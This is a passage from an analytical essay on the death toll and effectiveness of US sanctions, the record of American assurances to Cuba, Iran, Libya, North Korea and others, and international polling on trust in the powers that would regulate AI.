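Supporters of the 2003 invasion also used the false figures. Tony Blair told the Chilcot inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had been 130 per 1,000 under Saddam, or about 90,000 deaths a year, and had since fallen to 40 per 1,000.

Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions severely restricted imports of food and medicine and that Iraqis lived in extremely harsh conditions. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a health ministry analysis that found a 90% cut in health funding during the 1990s, and reports more malnutrition and shortages of medical supplies. But income per head had already fallen 57% between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, so sanctions made an existing collapse worse. All three later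 surveys suggest a slight rise in child deaths between 1990 and 1991, a period that also included American bombing and two uprisings.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the deaths that sanctions caused. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts an estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths in 1991–98, from the war and sanctions together, with another of at most 68,000 in 1991–96. The higher estimate depends on the discredited survey. Still, even a small effect on the child mortality rate would mean many deaths. Blair's figures imply about 690,000 births a year, so if sanctions had kept mortality 10 per 1,000 higher than it would otherwise have been, nearly 7,000 more children would have died each year. Dyson and Cetorelli call the sanctions "a very small part" of the troubles Saddam brought on Iraq, but child mortality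 alone can't show that, because sanctions can ruin incomes and schooling without killing children.

In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, whether the sanctions on Iraq were worth the deaths of half a million Iraqi children, and she said they were. She later said she regretted the answer. The number was wrong, but she did not dispute it at the time, so her reply is some evidence of how much harm to civilians an American official was prepared to defend.

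### A worldwide estimate of deaths

Most research on sanctions and health has been too weak to separate their effects from those of war or bad government. Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023), in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, found 31 studies that met their main criteria, and only one used methods that imitate an experiment. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot tried to do better with data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Their basic model is

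$$\ln m_{it} = \beta S_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $m_{it}$ is the death rate for one age group in country $i$ in year $t$, and $S_{it}$ is 1 if the country is under sanctions and 0 otherwise. $X_{it}$ includes income, female schooling, democracy and war. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between countries, $\tau_t$ absorbs worldwide changes such as new vaccines, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ is roughly the proportional rise in the death rate associated with sanctions. Holding income constant may make $\beta$ too small, since sanctions can kill people by making them poorer.

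But governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They found no significant difference in death rates in the three years before sanctions began. Infant deaths were then about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions, 9% higher in the next three, and 11% higher after that. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly as a kind of natural experiment, because countries that vote unlike the United States or Europe are more likely to face their sanctions. If voting has no other connection with death rates, any link between the two should reflect the effect of sanctions.

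The researchers estimate that unilateral sanctions, those imposed by the United States or the EU without a parallel UN regime, caused 564,258 deaths a year in 2012–21, with a 95% range of 367,838 to 760,677. This is several times the 106,000 annual battle deaths and close to some estimates of all deaths from war. Over the half-century studied, children under five made up 51% of the deaths they attribute to sanctions of all kinds. American sanctions account for most of the effect. When the researchers tested American and EU unilateral sanctions together, the American ones had a significant effect in six of seven age groups and the European ones in none. They found no significant effect for UN sanctions.

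A coup or a crackdown can raise mortality and bring on sanctions in the same year. Death rates would then rise only after the sanctions began, even if the sanctions had no effect, so the check on timing does not rule out the coup or crackdown as the cause. A government that often votes against the United States may also run its economy or its hospitals differently. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say most of their results hold when they control for trade and economic policy.

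The total is also much less precise than it looks. The main model treats a mild restriction and a near-total embargo alike, and the researchers apply an average effect to every sanctioned country. They say the deaths they attribute to sanctions are 3.6% of all deaths in those countries, which implies that nearly 16 million people die there each year from all causes, more than a quarter of the world total. The list must therefore include some very populous countries, so a small error in the average effect would add or remove a great many deaths.

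The result for UN sanctions is puzzling given what happened in Iraq. *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025) broadly supports the study but points out that earlier research by Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier found UN sanctions more harmful than American ones. Rodríguez and colleagues say their own data do not rule out a substantial UN effect. Iran is also an awkward case, because Majdzadeh, in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (2026), sees no clear break in Iranian life expectancy that matches major changes in sanctions, although the country has been under some of the world's heaviest. He thinks the harm appears earlier, in medicine shortages, interrupted treatment and higher costs.

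Rodríguez directs the non-profit Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in litigation involving that country. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank long critical of American sanctions, funded the study. These interests don't make the statistics wrong, but they are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the work.

Estimates of how sanctions affected Venezuela depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without them. Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs estimated in 2019 that American sanctions had caused more than 40,000 deaths there in 2017–18. Economists objected in Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* that conditions had been deteriorating well before the financial sanctions of August 2017. More recently, three economists claimed that Venezuela would have done worse without sanctions. Rodríguez (2026) replied in *On the implausibility of the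 benign sanctions hypothesis* that their projections implied a 98% fall in GDP, leaving income per head at $107, far below that of the poorest country on earth. If their model does imply this, it is not credible, but rejecting it does not establish how many people sanctions killed.

It seems more likely than not that sanctions raise death rates on average, especially among young children. The claim that they cause half a million deaths a year is much less certain.

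### How often sanctions work

Harm to civilians might be easier to defend if sanctions reliably stopped wars or repression. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known list of sanctions cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 as successes, about one in three. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied them. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, so a partial result could qualify.

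In 1997, Robert Pape re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted only five. He thought that military force had settled 18 of them and that the target had made no real concession in eight. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and found three impossible to judge. On his count, the overall success rate was about 4%.

Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, so he excluded cases in which force had produced the result. Elliott replied that governments often combine the two, and that sanctions can contribute without being decisive. Both counts omit some threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions, so both probably understate the value of economic pressure. The 18 cases Pape excluded because of force should worry targets more than sanctioning governments, because sanctions can weaken a country before an attack, and a government that holds out may still face force.

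A larger edition of the list, published in 2007, reported success in about half the cases where the aim was a modest policy change, but in under a third of those where it was regime change. It also reported that sanctions worked better against friendly countries than against long-standing opponents, whose governments expect further demands and have less to lose by refusing.

South Africa is the usual example of sanctions in a good cause. In 1986 Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and banned many South African imports and new American investment in the country. The law set five conditions for relief, including freeing Nelson Mandela and opening talks with representatives of the black majority. George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in July 1991 after judging that South Africa had met all five, although Mandela's party, the African National Congress, objected that some political prisoners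 were still in jail. The country held its first election open to all races in 1994. Sanctions were only one of several causes. Foreign banks had already refused to renew loans in 1985, and internal resistance and the end of the Cold War also mattered. Still, many leaders of the oppressed population had asked for sanctions, and the United States kept its promise of relief to a government it had condemned.

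The Security Council also acted quickly for Yugoslavia, suspending its economic sanctions in November 1995, the day after the parties initialled a peace deal for Bosnia. But the United States kept blocking loans from international lenders to Yugoslavia until Yugoslavia met further demands. Iran fared worse, because the United States restored its sanctions in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal. The sanctions on Iraq were at least partly effective, since they helped stop Saddam from rebuilding his weapons.

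### Cuba in 2026

The United States has kept an embargo on Cuba since 1962. In late January 2026, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied the island with oil, a measure much like a secondary sanction because it punishes third countries for trading with Cuba. Cuba had just lost its main oil supplier, Venezuela, after the United States seized Nicolás Maduro there. Cuba's whole national grid failed three times in March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. By November, daily outages were lasting more than 24 hours, according to *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers* (Amiri, 2026).

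On 5 November the administration cleared the way for sanctions on Cuba's electronics, manufacturing, marine and technology sectors. It also targeted eight organisations and two people, including two Chinese companies that it accused of procuring weapons and selling surveillance equipment to the Cuban government. Marco Rubio said Cuba's rulers were hoarding energy and technology while ordinary people lived with blackouts.

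The US government's wider aim is political change in Cuba. Senior officials have spoken of opening up the economy and the political system, possibly without President Miguel Díaz-Canel. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 bars the president from ending the embargo until Cuba has a transitional or elected government. Cuba's present rulers could therefore get full sanctions relief only by giving up power, much as in Iraq after Bush's statement of May 1991. John F. Kennedy's 1962 pledge was not to invade Cuba, so none of this breaks it.

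Much of Cuba's hardship has domestic causes. The Council on Foreign Relations points to long underinvestment in energy and other structural problems, which American measures then made worse. In recent years the Cuban state put far more money into hotels than into farming, even as food ran short. The embargo still permits some trade, and *Five Paths for Cuba After the US Midterms* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports $1.1 billion in American exports to the island in the first nine months of the year. Any percentage split of the blame would be guesswork, because the causes compound one another. A neglected grid that runs on imported oil fails sooner when the oil stops, and the US government knew the grid's condition when it made its threat.

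The best-documented health trend in Cuba is a rise in child deaths that began well before 2026. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths of children under five rose from 6.0 to 8.3 per 1,000 births over a decade. Two of the paper's four authors work at institutes in Havana, and it also gives an infant rate of 9.9, which is impossible for the same period and population because under-five deaths include infant deaths. The rise cannot measure the effect of the oil restriction, which had barely begun when the paper was published. Long blackouts plausibly endanger hospital patients and spoil refrigerated medicine, but if Majdzadeh is right about Iran, national death rates will be among the last figures to show the damage.

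## Explicit assurances followed from promise to outcome

### Cuba, 1962

The United States has not invaded Cuba since John F. Kennedy pledged in 1962 that it would not, although most presidents since then have wanted the Cuban government gone. Kennedy made the pledge to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Fidel Castro had no part in the bargain. Khrushchev had put nuclear missiles on the island after the United States backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961.

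Letters published by the State Department show that Khrushchev asked for much more than he got. On 26 October he wanted the United States to declare that it would neither invade Cuba nor support anyone else who intended to. The next day he also asked for a promise not to interfere in Cuba's internal affairs. Kennedy (1962), in *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba*, offered only "assurances against an invasion of Cuba", and only once the United Nations could verify that the missiles were gone and would not return. The promise never covered sabotage or embargoes.

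The missiles left, but Castro would not admit inspectors, so Kennedy's advisers concluded that they could give only a conditional assurance against invasion. Secretary of State Dean Rusk pointed out that a statement containing all the conditions sounded as if the United States were ready to invade, according to the State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee*. In *The President's News Conference* on 20 November, Kennedy (1962) said there would be peace in the Caribbean if Cuba stayed free of offensive weapons, under adequate verification, and did not export communist aggression.

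Khrushchev saw the commitment problem in this arrangement three decades before Fearon's article. In December he wrote that the Soviet Union had already done its part, while the American commitments were long-term and their fulfilment would be harder to demonstrate. He wanted them to be registered at the UN and to outlast Kennedy's presidency. The negotiators never agreed on a text, and a White House memorandum of 1970 called the understanding "an implicit one, which was never formally buttoned down".

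According to a historians' note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy also secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. He had removed them by April 1963. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", meaning statements that are easy to make and so prove little. Kennedy kept this one, perhaps because it required a single act that Moscow could easily check.

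Covert operations against Cuba continued. In June 1963 officials discussed raids by exile groups based outside the United States, with every possible trace of American involvement hidden, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). At a White House meeting that November, the CIA reported four successful sabotage operations, against a power plant, oil storage, a sawmill and a floating crane. It had lost about 25 agents, dead or captured, in a year. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that those at the meeting agreed to go ahead with the next raids, despite doubts about whether they were worth the risk. Lyndon Johnson stopped the CIA's sabotage raids in April 1964. The operations did not break Kennedy's pledge, because none was an invasion, but they clearly broke the wider ban on intervention in the Organization of American States' charter.

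The pledge also survived a change of party in the White House. Richard Nixon's administration confirmed it in August 1970, when Moscow asked about it. The Americans then discovered a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger describes telling the Soviet ambassador that the base had to be removed. Moscow answered that it would keep to the 1962 understanding as long as the United States did. Both governments had something to lose by breaking the understanding until the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991.

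In May 2026 Donald Trump said that earlier presidents had considered intervening in Cuba and "it looks like I'll be the one that does it" (WTOP News, *Rubio doubtful of diplomacy with Cuba as Trump raises new threat*, 2026). By September he expected a deal and did not think he would need the military (Jamaica Observer, *Trump rules out military action on Cuba*, 2026). In October he told a rally that warships returning from Iran could stop 50 yards off the Cuban coast. Moments later Marco Rubio invited Cubans who wanted change to work with the CIA (The Korea Times, *Trump at South Florida rally revives the idea of military intervention*, 2026). On 12 November Trump said in a radio interview that he wanted to "get Cuba done" before leaving office and would "certainly consider" using force (O'Connor, *Can Cuba Survive Two More Years of Trump?*, 2026). Cuba announced wartime preparations the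 next day. The Rio Times' *Trump Puts a Timeline on Cuba Action* found no public sign of American forces moving toward the island and noted that the interviewer had not pressed Trump on whether an attack would be legal.

An American lawyer could argue that invading Cuba would break no promise. Cuba never admitted the inspectors, and it later armed rebels in Latin America and sent troops to Angola. The Soviet Union, which received the pledge, no longer exists. But Nixon knew about the missing inspections when he reaffirmed the pledge, which weakens the claim that it never took effect.

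### The Algiers Accords, 1981

Iran got the written promise that Khrushchev had wanted for Cuba. In the declaration that ended the hostage crisis, the United States pledged "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs" (Government of Algeria (1981)). After 444 days, Iran released the last 52 American hostages on 20 January 1981, the day Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter (KIOS's *7 key points in U.S.-Iran relations since 1953* (2026)).

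The two governments did not trust each other, so Algeria acted as the intermediary. The United States moved nearly $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets into an account under Algerian control, and Algeria released the money once the hostages had left. Iran also had to keep a fund topped up to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a tribunal in The Hague. Those claimants eventually received more than $2 billion. Reagan's administration had criticised the deal but announced within a month that it would honour the terms.

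Patell and Guest suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States would place resources in escrow and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. At Algiers, the United States put up no money to back its non-intervention pledge, and nobody defined "internal affairs". The naval battles of the 1980s, which NDTV's *Iran, US Have Been At War For Decades* (2026) describes, grew out of attacks on shipping and arguably did not violate the pledge. In 1995 Congress secretly approved about $18 million for covert action against Iran's government, which is harder to excuse. The World's *Algiers Accords bind US to non-interference in Iran* (2016) argues that the pledge also covers sanctions, and says that the accords are famous in Iran but almost unknown in the United States. Ordinary trade restrictions may not count as intervention. But no reasonable reading of the pledge allows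 what happened in 2026, when the United States joined Israel in a war that killed Iran's supreme leader on its first day, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government.

Iran has brought a claim in The Hague over the war of June 2025, asking for compensation and a guarantee that it won't happen again (Mail.ru's *Иран подал иск против США в арбитражный суд Гааги*). In June 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the memorandum then under negotiation would commit the United States not to interfere in Iran again (AiF's *Аракчи* (2026)). If he was right, Iran was accepting much the same assurance it had received 45 years earlier.

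### Panama and the Philippines

In September 1977 Carter and General Omar Torrijos, Panama's military ruler, signed two treaties. One gave Panama the canal at the end of 1999, and the other made it permanently neutral. The Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one more than the required two-thirds. Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, yet as president he carried out the treaties. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989 and removed Manuel Noriega, although the Senate had declared in 1978 that American rights under the neutrality treaty included no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. But Panama still took over the canal on schedule, on 31 December 1999.

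In December 2024, Trump began demanding that Panama give the canal back. Before his inauguration he refused to rule out military force, and in his inaugural address he said "we're taking it back". He claimed that China was operating the canal. A Panamanian public authority runs it, though a Hong Kong company then ran ports at both ends. Panama kept the canal, but in April 2025 it agreed to let American troops train at Panamanian bases.

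The American departure from the Philippines depended on the lease for the bases having an end date. In 1966 the two governments had shortened the lease so that it would end in September 1991. The Philippine Senate then rejected a new treaty by 12 votes to 11, and the last American forces left Subic Bay in November 1992. A volcanic eruption had already wrecked the main air base and the Cold War was over, so the United States lost much less by leaving than it would have ten years earlier. At Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where the lease has no end date and both governments must agree to end it, the Americans have stayed despite Cuban objections since the revolution.

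### What Moscow heard in 1990

On 9 February 1990 James Baker, the American secretary of state, asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, or one inside it with an assurance that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, told Gorbachev something similar the next day. Within weeks Washington dropped the wording about NATO's jurisdiction, because it would have left half of Germany outside the alliance's protection.

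The treaty on German unification, signed that September, kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany after Soviet forces left. It put no limit on other countries joining NATO. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic became members in 1999, and the Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union, followed in 2004.

Joshua Shifrinson argues in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that the United States broke an informal assurance. Cold War governments often relied on spoken understandings, as they had over Cuba, and several Western leaders gave Moscow reason to think NATO would not expand. Mark Kramer had disputed earlier versions of this claim in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009). He points out that the talks concerned Germany and that the Soviet alliance still existed, so nobody was negotiating about Poland. Gorbachev said in 2014 that NATO's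 wider expansion had not come up, but he thought it violated the spirit of what Western leaders had told him.

Mary Sarotte's account in *Not One Inch* (2021) fits the documents best. Baker suggested a limit on NATO's expansion while bargaining, and Gorbachev gave up his position in Germany without getting the limit in writing. Since the two sides never settled whether the limit went beyond Germany, the episode is a poor example of either a broken promise or a kept one. The written terms have mostly held, although Moscow says they were breached in 2024, when a naval headquarters with officers from several allies opened in Rostock. A pledge to exclude Poland would also have taken the choice about joining away from Poles, who had no part in the talks.

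### North Korea, 1994 and 2005

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactors under international inspection. The United States agreed to arrange two reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and to arrange 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in the meantime. It also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton did not submit the agreement to the Senate. Less than three weeks after the agreement, his party lost Congress to Republicans who disliked it. Oil shipments often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002.

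Inspectors confirmed the plutonium freeze for eight years. But by the late 1990s North Korea was secretly seeking uranium-enrichment technology with Pakistan's help. The framework had committed it to carry out an agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. George W. Bush's officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. Both sides had fallen short of their commitments, but the enrichment programme was the more serious failure because it undermined the purpose of the deal.

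In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons, and the United States said it had "no intention to attack or invade". Four days earlier, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, which led to the freezing of about $25 million. North Korea stayed away from the talks for a year and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The United States has not attacked North Korea. But a statement of present intention is weaker than a promise, and North Korea had strong protection without the statement, since its artillery could kill thousands of people in Seoul before anyone could destroy or suppress the guns.

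### Libya's disarmament

Muammar Gaddafi's envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. He had spent years trying to escape sanctions imposed after the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, so fear of invasion was probably only one of his reasons. In October the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

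Bush said the same day that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), think it was essential to the deal that Washington had stopped seeking regime change and demanded only changes in Libya's policies. But no government has published an American promise not to attack Libya. In the nearest known text, a 2006 letter, Britain promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. That promise did not cover conventional bombing by Britain.

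The United States delivered the rewards it had offered. It lifted most sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya handed over its centrifuge equipment and a bomb design, and destroyed more than 3,000 unfilled chemical bombs. But in 2009 it delayed returning some highly enriched uranium to Russia while complaining that disarmament had brought too little in return, and after Gaddafi's fall the new authorities found chemical weapons he had never declared.

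In March 2011, a little over seven years after the announcement, American and British forces joined the air campaign that ended in Gaddafi's overthrow. According to the published texts, this broke no assurance given in 2003. A defender could add that the bargain could not sensibly be read as protecting a ruler while he attacked his own population. But Gaddafi had disarmed partly because he thought it would make him safe from these governments, and they had encouraged him to think so. Another ruler considering disarmament would care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about whether a written promise had been broken.

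It is much less certain that his weapons would have saved him. Libya had assembled few of its centrifuges and was years from a bomb. It might have built one by 2011, or its programme might have kept failing, or an air strike might have destroyed it.

Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". After North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016, its state media cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who had died after giving up their nuclear programmes. Dan Coats, then the head of American intelligence, told a conference in 2017 that the unfortunate lesson of Libya was to get nuclear weapons and never give them up.

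US officials made the comparison worse in the spring of 2018, before Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un. John Bolton proposed the "Libya model", meaning the quick removal of equipment from Libya in 2003 and 2004. Trump then used the phrase to mean Gaddafi's destruction, and Vice-President Mike Pence warned that Kim could end the same way if he made no deal. A North Korean official called Pence a "political dummy", and Trump cancelled the meeting, then revived it. At Singapore in June, Trump promised "security guarantees" and Kim reaffirmed a commitment to denuclearisation, but neither undertaking had any detail. Their talks collapsed the next year.

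North Korea had tested two nuclear bombs before anyone attacked Gaddafi, so his fate did not cause its programme. North Korea would probably have found other reasons to keep its weapons. But what happened in Libya gave it an argument that American officials found hard to answer, and other governments could check the facts themselves.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on a text of more than 150 pages. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, both for 15 years. It would remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions, and the United States said it would not reimpose those it had lifted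 as long as Iran complied.

Barack Obama did not submit the nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty because he could not have won the two-thirds vote needed to ratify it. His State Department told Congress that the deal was an unsigned set of "political commitments". The Security Council endorsed it unanimously. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

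Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, and sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016. The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran twice went slightly over the limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected it each time. The Trump administration certified Iranian compliance in April and July 2017. In October it declined to certify again, mainly because it considered the sanctions relief out of proportion to what Iran had given up. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew and began to restore the sanctions. The next day the head of the IAEA said again that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

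Critics had serious objections to the deal. Its main limits would expire, and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for militias abroad. In early 2018 Israeli agents also stole an archive from Tehran which confirmed that Iran had lied about its earlier nuclear weapons research. These were reasons to want a different deal, or never to have made this one, but they did not show that Iran was breaking the limits it had accepted. The United States therefore broke its promise when the Trump administration left without completing the deal's procedure for complaints.

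Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. They had little success because their companies would not risk losing access to the American market. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, the American withdrawal in 2018 led Iran to ask for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it. Biden's officials said they could not give one because no president could bind a successor in that way, which was true of an executive agreement.

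### Russia's promise to Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up a possible deterrent rather than a working one. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

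Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had made no promises. By that reasoning any change of government could cancel an assurance. Russia had also recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty. Both parliaments had ratified it, but ratification did not restrain a president whose parliament could not oppose him.

The United States and Britain promised little more than not to attack Ukraine themselves and to ask the Security Council to act if anyone used nuclear weapons against it, so neither was obliged to fight for Ukraine. Belarus, an autocracy, had received the same assurances. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions amounted to economic coercion, the American embassy denied any breach but also replied that the memorandum was not legally binding. The American government thus played down the force of an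 assurance once a partner it disliked tried to rely on it, though this was far less harmful than invading a neighbour.

### The outcomes side by side

| Promise | Form | Did the other side comply? | What happened | What preserved or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invasion of Cuba, 1962 | Letters and public statements | Missiles removed, inspectors refused | No invasion in 64 years, but covert attacks | Soviet interest until 1991, then the cost of an invasion |
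| Panama Canal, 1977 | Ratified treaties | Yes | Handed over on time in 1999 | Fixed date, later presidents' consent |
| Non-intervention in Iran, 1981 | Executive agreement | Yes, hostages released | Arguably broken by 1995, plainly by 2026 | No penalty or definition |
| NATO remarks to Moscow, 1990 | Spoken | Accepted German unity | NATO expanded from 1999 | Disputed scope, Soviet collapse |
| Limits in eastern Germany, 1990 | Ratified treaty | Yes | Largely kept | Narrow terms |
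| Philippine bases, to 1991 | Executive agreement with an end date | Yes | American forces left in 1992 | Expiry, end of the Cold War |
| North Korea, 1994 | Executive agreement | Plutonium frozen, enrichment sought | Collapsed after eight years | Defaults on both sides |
| Ukraine's borders, 1994 (Russia) | Signed memorandum | Yes | Broken after 20 years | Russian attack |
| Libya, 2003 | Public statements | Mostly | Rewards delivered, regime overthrown in 2011 | Revolt, no published pledge against attack |
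| North Korea, 2005 | Joint statement of intention | No | No American attack | North Korean deterrent |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitments | Yes | Sanctions relief lasted under 28 months | New president |

The table's eleven cases don't show how often the United States keeps its word. Most are famous because they went wrong or nearly did, and a promise that holds seldom produces a crisis or a declassified file. The Iran deal, for example, is far better known than the American withdrawal from Subic Bay. The table also leaves out hundreds of routine agreements on trade, fishing and air travel. The cases can suggest how the promises that lasted differed from the others, but eleven are too few to prove it.

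Ratified promises did better than the rest. One reason may be that presidents send the Senate only promises that already have broad support, and that support may matter more than the legal form. Ratification doesn't guarantee compliance, since the United States ratified the charter that bans intervention in the Americas and still intervened. The ratified promises here were also easier to keep. The promise to Panama required one transfer on a known date, while the promise to Iran required every future president to leave the country alone. A guarantee of noninterference like the one Aschenbrenner wants to offer China would resemble the promise to Iran, and it would probably struggle to get 67 votes in the Senate.

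Every American promise in the table that clearly failed did so under a different president from the one who made it. This is partly because a president serves at most eight years and most of these promises had no end date. But the Iran deal ended because the new president had campaigned against it, which is a clear case of a type shift. A president can also honour a treaty he has attacked, as Reagan did with the canal, especially when breaking it would have serious consequences. Carter had warned in 1978 that defending the canal in a hostile country might take 100,000 troops.

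The target's power to retaliate seems to matter at least as much. The United States held back from Cuba while Moscow protected it and from North Korea throughout, but it attacked Libya and Iran, which had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to fight for them. The main exception is Cuba, which no president has invaded even though it has been weak and without a protector since 1991. For most of that time, an invasion offered the United States little except a long occupation. That may be changing. Theodore Henken, a Cuba specialist who spoke to O'Connor, thinks Trump might now try for an easy "win" with a raid on Cuba's leaders like the one in Caracas.

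## What surveys and experiments show about trust

### Trust in the AI powers

In early 2025, before either American attack on Iran, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that the median shares who did were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, while the median shares who did not were 34%, 48% and 60%. The samples were nationally representative, and IT-Online gives the total as 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus two separate surveys of Americans. Trust in people's own governments was slightly higher. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55%, with the highest figure in India and the lowest in Greece.

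At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to regulate AI, as did at least half in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. Most European publics surveyed distrusted it. Liberal societies were therefore not consistently more willing than others to trust a liberal power with AI. Nigerians, Kenyans, South Africans and Indonesians were also more likely to trust China than to distrust it, so some of their trust in the United States may reflect optimism about AI. In most countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted every regulator more.

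Trust also depended heavily on general feelings about a country. Among Turks who liked the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. The question was about regulating AI effectively, not using it with restraint. Someone could expect Washington to write good safety rules and still expect it to bully weaker countries. The survey also left out China, Russia, Iran and every Arab country.

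### The fall in America's standing

A larger Pew survey covered 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026, including the first weeks of the Iran war. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with earlier years for 20 countries. The median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, while China's rose from 32% to 46%.

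More people still think the American government respects its citizens' freedoms than think the Chinese government does (medians of 39% and 26%). But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, while only 45% said so of China. Evidently, many people do not assume that a government that respects freedom at home will show restraint abroad. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the share who see the United States as interfering has not changed significantly since 2023, so this belief predates Trump's second term. China has not won general trust either, and Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) notes continuing worries about territorial conflict and Chinese interference.

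The Democracy Perception Index, which the polling firm Nira Data produces with the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, also shows a steep fall in ratings of the United States. It rates countries from −100% to +100%. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the United States fell from +22% to −16% in two years, putting it behind Russia at −11% and China at +7%. But China's rating also fell, from +14% in 2025, according to ScienceBlog (2025), while Pew shows it rising over the same year. The two polls cover different countries. The index surveyed more than 94,000 people in 98 countries, according to Ground News' *Poll* (2026).

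Neither poll shows how much of the decline comes from broken promises. Al-Monitor notes that the index gave no reason for the decline, and the possible causes include tariffs, cuts in aid to Ukraine, threats to take Greenland and the Iran war. Aris (2026), in *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*, reports that 85 of the 98 countries sided with Greenland. Someone who turned against the United States over tariffs has learned that its policy can hurt other countries, but little about whether it keeps its word.

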